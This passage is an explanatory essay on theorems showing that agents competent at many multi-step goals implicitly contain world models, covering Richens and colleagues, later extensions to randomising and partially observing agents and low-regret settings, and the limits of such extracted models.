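The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite position in *Intelligence without representation* (1991). He held that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can come from a loop of sensing and acting. A robot that turns whenever it touches a wall needs no map of the walls. It also avoids the compounding errors of long rollouts, because it observes the real world at every step. Engineers have since built *model-free* systems, which learn what to do without separately learning to predict, and some of them handle many different tasks. However, researchers have found signs of implicit world models inside such systems. Richens and colleagues set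 out to prove that these models do not arise by chance.

### General agents and their goals

Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states, where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action, and do not change over time. The agent sees the state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other.

A simple goal specifies a set of acceptable states or actions and whether the agent must reach one now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of simple goals, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, through a fixed series of actions that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault.

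The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. It has a *failure rate* of at most δ if, for every goal up to a certain depth,

$$P(\text{the agent succeeds}) \;\ge\; (1-\delta) \times P(\text{the best possible agent succeeds}) .$$

An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to achieve a goal at least 45% of the time if the best possible agent achieves it 50% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent does not choose at random, but assumes nothing else about how it works inside or how it was trained.

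### Reading a probability off the agent's choices

Suppose a robot's push opens a sticking door 30% of the time, and someone wants to work out this figure from the robot's choices alone. They give the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can switch on a red light, and then the door must open on at most k of its next 10 pushes, or it can switch on a green light, and then the door must open on more than k of them. Its first action commits it to one light, and after that it can only keep returning to the door and pushing. The better choice therefore depends only on k and on how likely the door is to open when pushed.

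| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | green |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | green |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | green |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | red |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | red |

The best possible agent changes from green to red at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 3/10. Ten pushes allow only a rough estimate, since the agent would change at k = 3 for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.355. A weaker agent makes the estimate even less precise. With a failure rate of 0.4, the robot could already choose red at k = 2, because 38% is more than six tenths of 62%.

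The general bound follows from the same reasoning. Let p be the probability of the transition, N the number of trials and X the number of successes, and let k* be the first value at which the agent chooses "at most k". It chose "more than k" one step earlier. For both choices to respect the failure rate, X ≤ k* and X ≥ k* must each have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), or 47% for a failure rate of 0.1. So k* cannot be far out in either tail. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the chance that X is at least t standard deviations above its mean is at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same holds below the mean. This puts k* within √(Np(1 − p)/(1 − δ)) of the mean, Np. Each trial adds two sub-goals and the first action adds one, so the depth n is 2N + 1. Dividing by N then gives

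$$|\hat p - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 at depth 51 (25 trials) and 0.033 at depth 501 (250 trials). Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 reveals this probability to within 0.1 at depth 501. For nearly perfect agents, the error falls faster, on the order of δ/√n + 1/n.

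Repeating the procedure for every transition recovers a complete world model. The agent has to be competent only at the goals of that depth that the procedure uses, about one for each value of k and each transition.

The procedure avoids the earlier difficulty of separating an agent's beliefs from its preferences, because the experimenter sets the goal. Richens and colleagues describe it as completing a set of three methods. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, *inverse reinforcement learning* infers the goal from a policy and an environment, and their method infers the environment from a policy and its goals.

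### Why immediate goals reveal nothing

The bound is useless at depth 1, where it divides by zero. Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better. An agent can be perfect at every goal of the form "be in one of these states at the next step" if it knows which action is most likely to lead there, even if it doesn't know how likely that is. For example, if pushing and kicking the door are equally likely to open it, either action is the best available, whether that probability is 10% or 90%. When all actions share the same probability, any policy is optimal whatever the probability is, so the probability can't be worked out from the policy.

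We can infer from the agent's choices that the action it takes is at least as good as the others, but estimating a probability requires something to compare it with. A longer goal provides that comparison by making the agent choose between few successes and many.

### Experiments with small simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents for each amount of data, using records of random actions. The table gives the average error of the recovered probabilities.

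| Steps of training data | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

At every depth, and with any amount of data, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked, and its error fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals with a low *average* failure rate. Asking about deeper goals helped only up to a point, probably because the procedure then returns what the agent has learned, including its mistakes. With 100 state-action pairs, an agent given 500 steps of data sees each pair only about five times on average.

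These agents learned an explicit model and planned with it. The procedure did not use that model, so the experiment confirms that one can extract a model from choices alone, but it is not evidence that agents without an explicit model contain one.

### Agents that randomise or cannot see the state

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumptions that the agent never randomises and that it sees the true state.

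For agents that randomise, the failure rate has to be below one half. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between the two lights always has at least half the success rate of the best possible agent, and its choices reveal nothing. The guarantee is also somewhat weaker. After N trials, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)\,L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N} , \qquad L = \ln \frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta} .$$

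For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, this is 0.189 at depth 51 and 0.046 at depth 501.

The result for partial observation is stranger, because it holds even if all states look identical to the agent. An agent that moves at random will eventually return to the door and push it as often as the goal requires, without knowing where it is. It needs knowledge only to choose the light at the start. The goals still refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell. The theorem fails if the goals refer to observations instead, because when all states look the same, the transition probabilities don't affect which policy is best, so the agent's choices can't reveal them. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result, since moving at random would then no longer be a good way to reach the door.

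Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that do not randomise. "At most 3 openings in 10 pushes" covers 176 different sequences, while a simpler goal offers a choice between just two, such as a run of successes and a run of failures. If a door opens 20% of the time, a single opening is slightly less likely than seven failures in a row (21%) but more likely than eight (17%). An agent that picks the likelier option in both comparisons shows that the door's probability of opening lies between 0.188 and 0.204. With such goals, the error shrinks on the order of (log n)/n if the agent is optimal or its failure rate is below one half.

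### What low average regret requires

Both theorems assume a limit on the failure rate for every goal the procedure uses. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that regret is low on average over a family of tasks, and also allows agents to randomise. The results are *selection theorems*, which derive properties of an agent's internal structure from its performance.

The proofs reduce each task to a bet. Suppose one side of the bet wins with probability ½ + m and the other with probability ½ − m, and the agent takes the worse side with probability w. As a share of the best success rate, its regret is

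$$w \times \frac{4m}{1+2m} .$$

If the better side wins 90% of the time, an agent with a regret of 5% bets on the worse side only 5.6% of the time. If the better side wins 55% of the time, the same regret allows the agent to bet on the worse side 27.5% of the time. Low regret therefore requires an agent to get the clear-cut questions right but allows it to get close ones wrong much more often.

For the counting goals, this gives a bound on the average error in the transition probabilities. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of trials grows, but another part is always at least as large as the average regret. With an average regret of 0.1, the bound cannot fall below 0.1 at any depth, because the agent might fail completely on a tenth of the goals. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, deeper goals could make up for a high failure rate only because the limit on that rate applied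 to every goal.

When the agent cannot see the state, Nayebi uses bets on what the agent will observe after a given series of actions. Bets at even odds are not enough to recover probabilities, because a perfect agent will bet on an outcome whether a hidden fact makes it 60% or 90% likely. The probabilities can be recovered by letting the agent choose between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varying that chance.

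This reverses the earlier calculation about people with different thresholds for carrying an umbrella. The average loss from acting on a wrong probability grows with the square of the error, so if the average loss is small, the error must be small too. With K evenly spaced lotteries, Nayebi proves that the average squared error is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). If the average regret over 50 lotteries is 0.001, the typical error is below 0.046.

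Low regret also requires memory. Suppose an outcome is 90% likely after one history and 10% likely after another, and both histories end with the same observation. An agent whose memory is in the same state after both will bet the same way each time, so its average regret over the two is at least 44%. Wen and colleagues showed that an accurate predictor has to remember what past data reveal about the future, and the memory requirement here is a corresponding result for a system that acts.

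Whether good decisions require good predictions depends on the tasks. If the same answer is almost always right, an agent that always gives it has low regret without needing to know anything, like the guard at the locked gate. Nayebi therefore assumes that, for each possible answer, clear-cut questions where that answer is right come up often enough.

In some families of tasks, the situation can switch and reverse the best bet without the latest observation showing it. The agent then has to keep track of which situation it is in. Nayebi compares this record to the role that emotions play in animals, without claiming that the agent feels anything. Nayebi also proves that two agents with vanishing regret on the same tasks will sort histories into the same groups, but only if neither draws distinctions that the tasks do not need. Real neural networks may well draw such distinctions.

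### What an agent can leave out of its model

An agent can achieve a deep goal without learning probabilities. A robot that has to visit 100 rooms in a certain order, with no time limit, has a goal of depth 100, but it is certain to succeed eventually by wandering at random. It could get there faster with a map of which rooms connect, even if the map left out how often each door sticks. The theorems depend on goals that the agent may fail to achieve and that require it to compare the chances of failure before it begins.

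Many useful systems never face such a range of goals. A system with one fixed goal can use a model that keeps only what affects value. The taxi models had no accurate map, yet they found short routes until they were forced to take detours. Neither case contradicts the theorem, because neither system was competent at a wide enough set of goals.

Even an agent that meets the theorem's conditions may contain no information about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the error bound at depth 51 and a failure rate of 0.1 is 0.021, twice the probability. In the procedure's 25 trials, there is a 78% chance that the event never happens, so "at most 0" is the better choice, just as it would be if the event were impossible. The better choice changes only at 69 trials, when the event becomes more likely than not to happen at least once.

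This could matter a great deal if the rare event is a crash. The theorem's goals can only succeed or fail, so a crash is no worse than any other failure. If a crash carried a large enough loss, an agent would need to distinguish a 1% chance of a crash from zero even for a single decision.

### Containing a model and using it

Richens and colleagues prove that one can calculate a world model from the agent's policy, but they state explicitly that this does not show that the agent uses such a model, for example to plan. The robot at the door could look up each goal in a printed list that gives the right light for every k. One could work out the door's probability from the line where the list changes from green to red, but the robot would never compute a forecast. Whoever wrote the list would have needed either a model or a great deal of trial and error.

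Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". In one sense this follows, because any agent that is competent at all these goals has a policy that contains the transition probabilities, however it was trained. The agent must therefore be at least as hard to learn as the model. They infer that where nobody can learn an accurate model in advance, an agent will have to learn during the task. But the theorem does not require the agent to have a separate part that predicts, and a model-free training method might produce the right policy directly.

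The result is also compatible with Brooks's view, because the agent in the theorem must choose a light before touching the door. If it could push the door 50 times first, it could start with no knowledge of the door and still choose well most of the time. An agent that uses the world as its own model does something similar. The theorem concerns what an agent must know before it acts, and an agent needs less of this knowledge in tasks where it can easily experiment.

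Conversely, an agent may contain more knowledge than its choices reveal. An agent that has an accurate model but plans badly can have a high failure rate, and the procedure might then recover very little of that model. Researchers who examine the activity inside a network may find knowledge that the procedure misses.

There is also a limit to what we can infer from an extracted model about new circumstances. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that a world model guides the agent and that the model is right about the effects of every decision in the present environment. They describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments whose effects are related to the patient's blood pressure. Suppose doctors want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. The table gives the success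 rates under two models that the AI might have.

| | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Present patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the drug, one model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the drug, other model | 80% | 40% |

Both models predict the same combinations of blood pressure and outcome for present patients under each treatment, so we cannot tell from any record of the AI's work with these patients which model it has. The models differ in how blood pressure and the outcome depend on each other, which matters only when something other than the treatment changes the blood pressure. Similarly, Richens and colleagues note that their theorem recovers the effects of the agent's actions but not the causal relations between things that happen at the same time. They say an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that an agent must learn such relations if it can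 adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment.

An agent's behaviour still provides some information about what it will do in new circumstances. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition for ruling out a decision by this kind of agent after such a change. This is generally easier when the new circumstances were already common among the cases the agent has handled. In the medical example, neither treatment can be ruled out.
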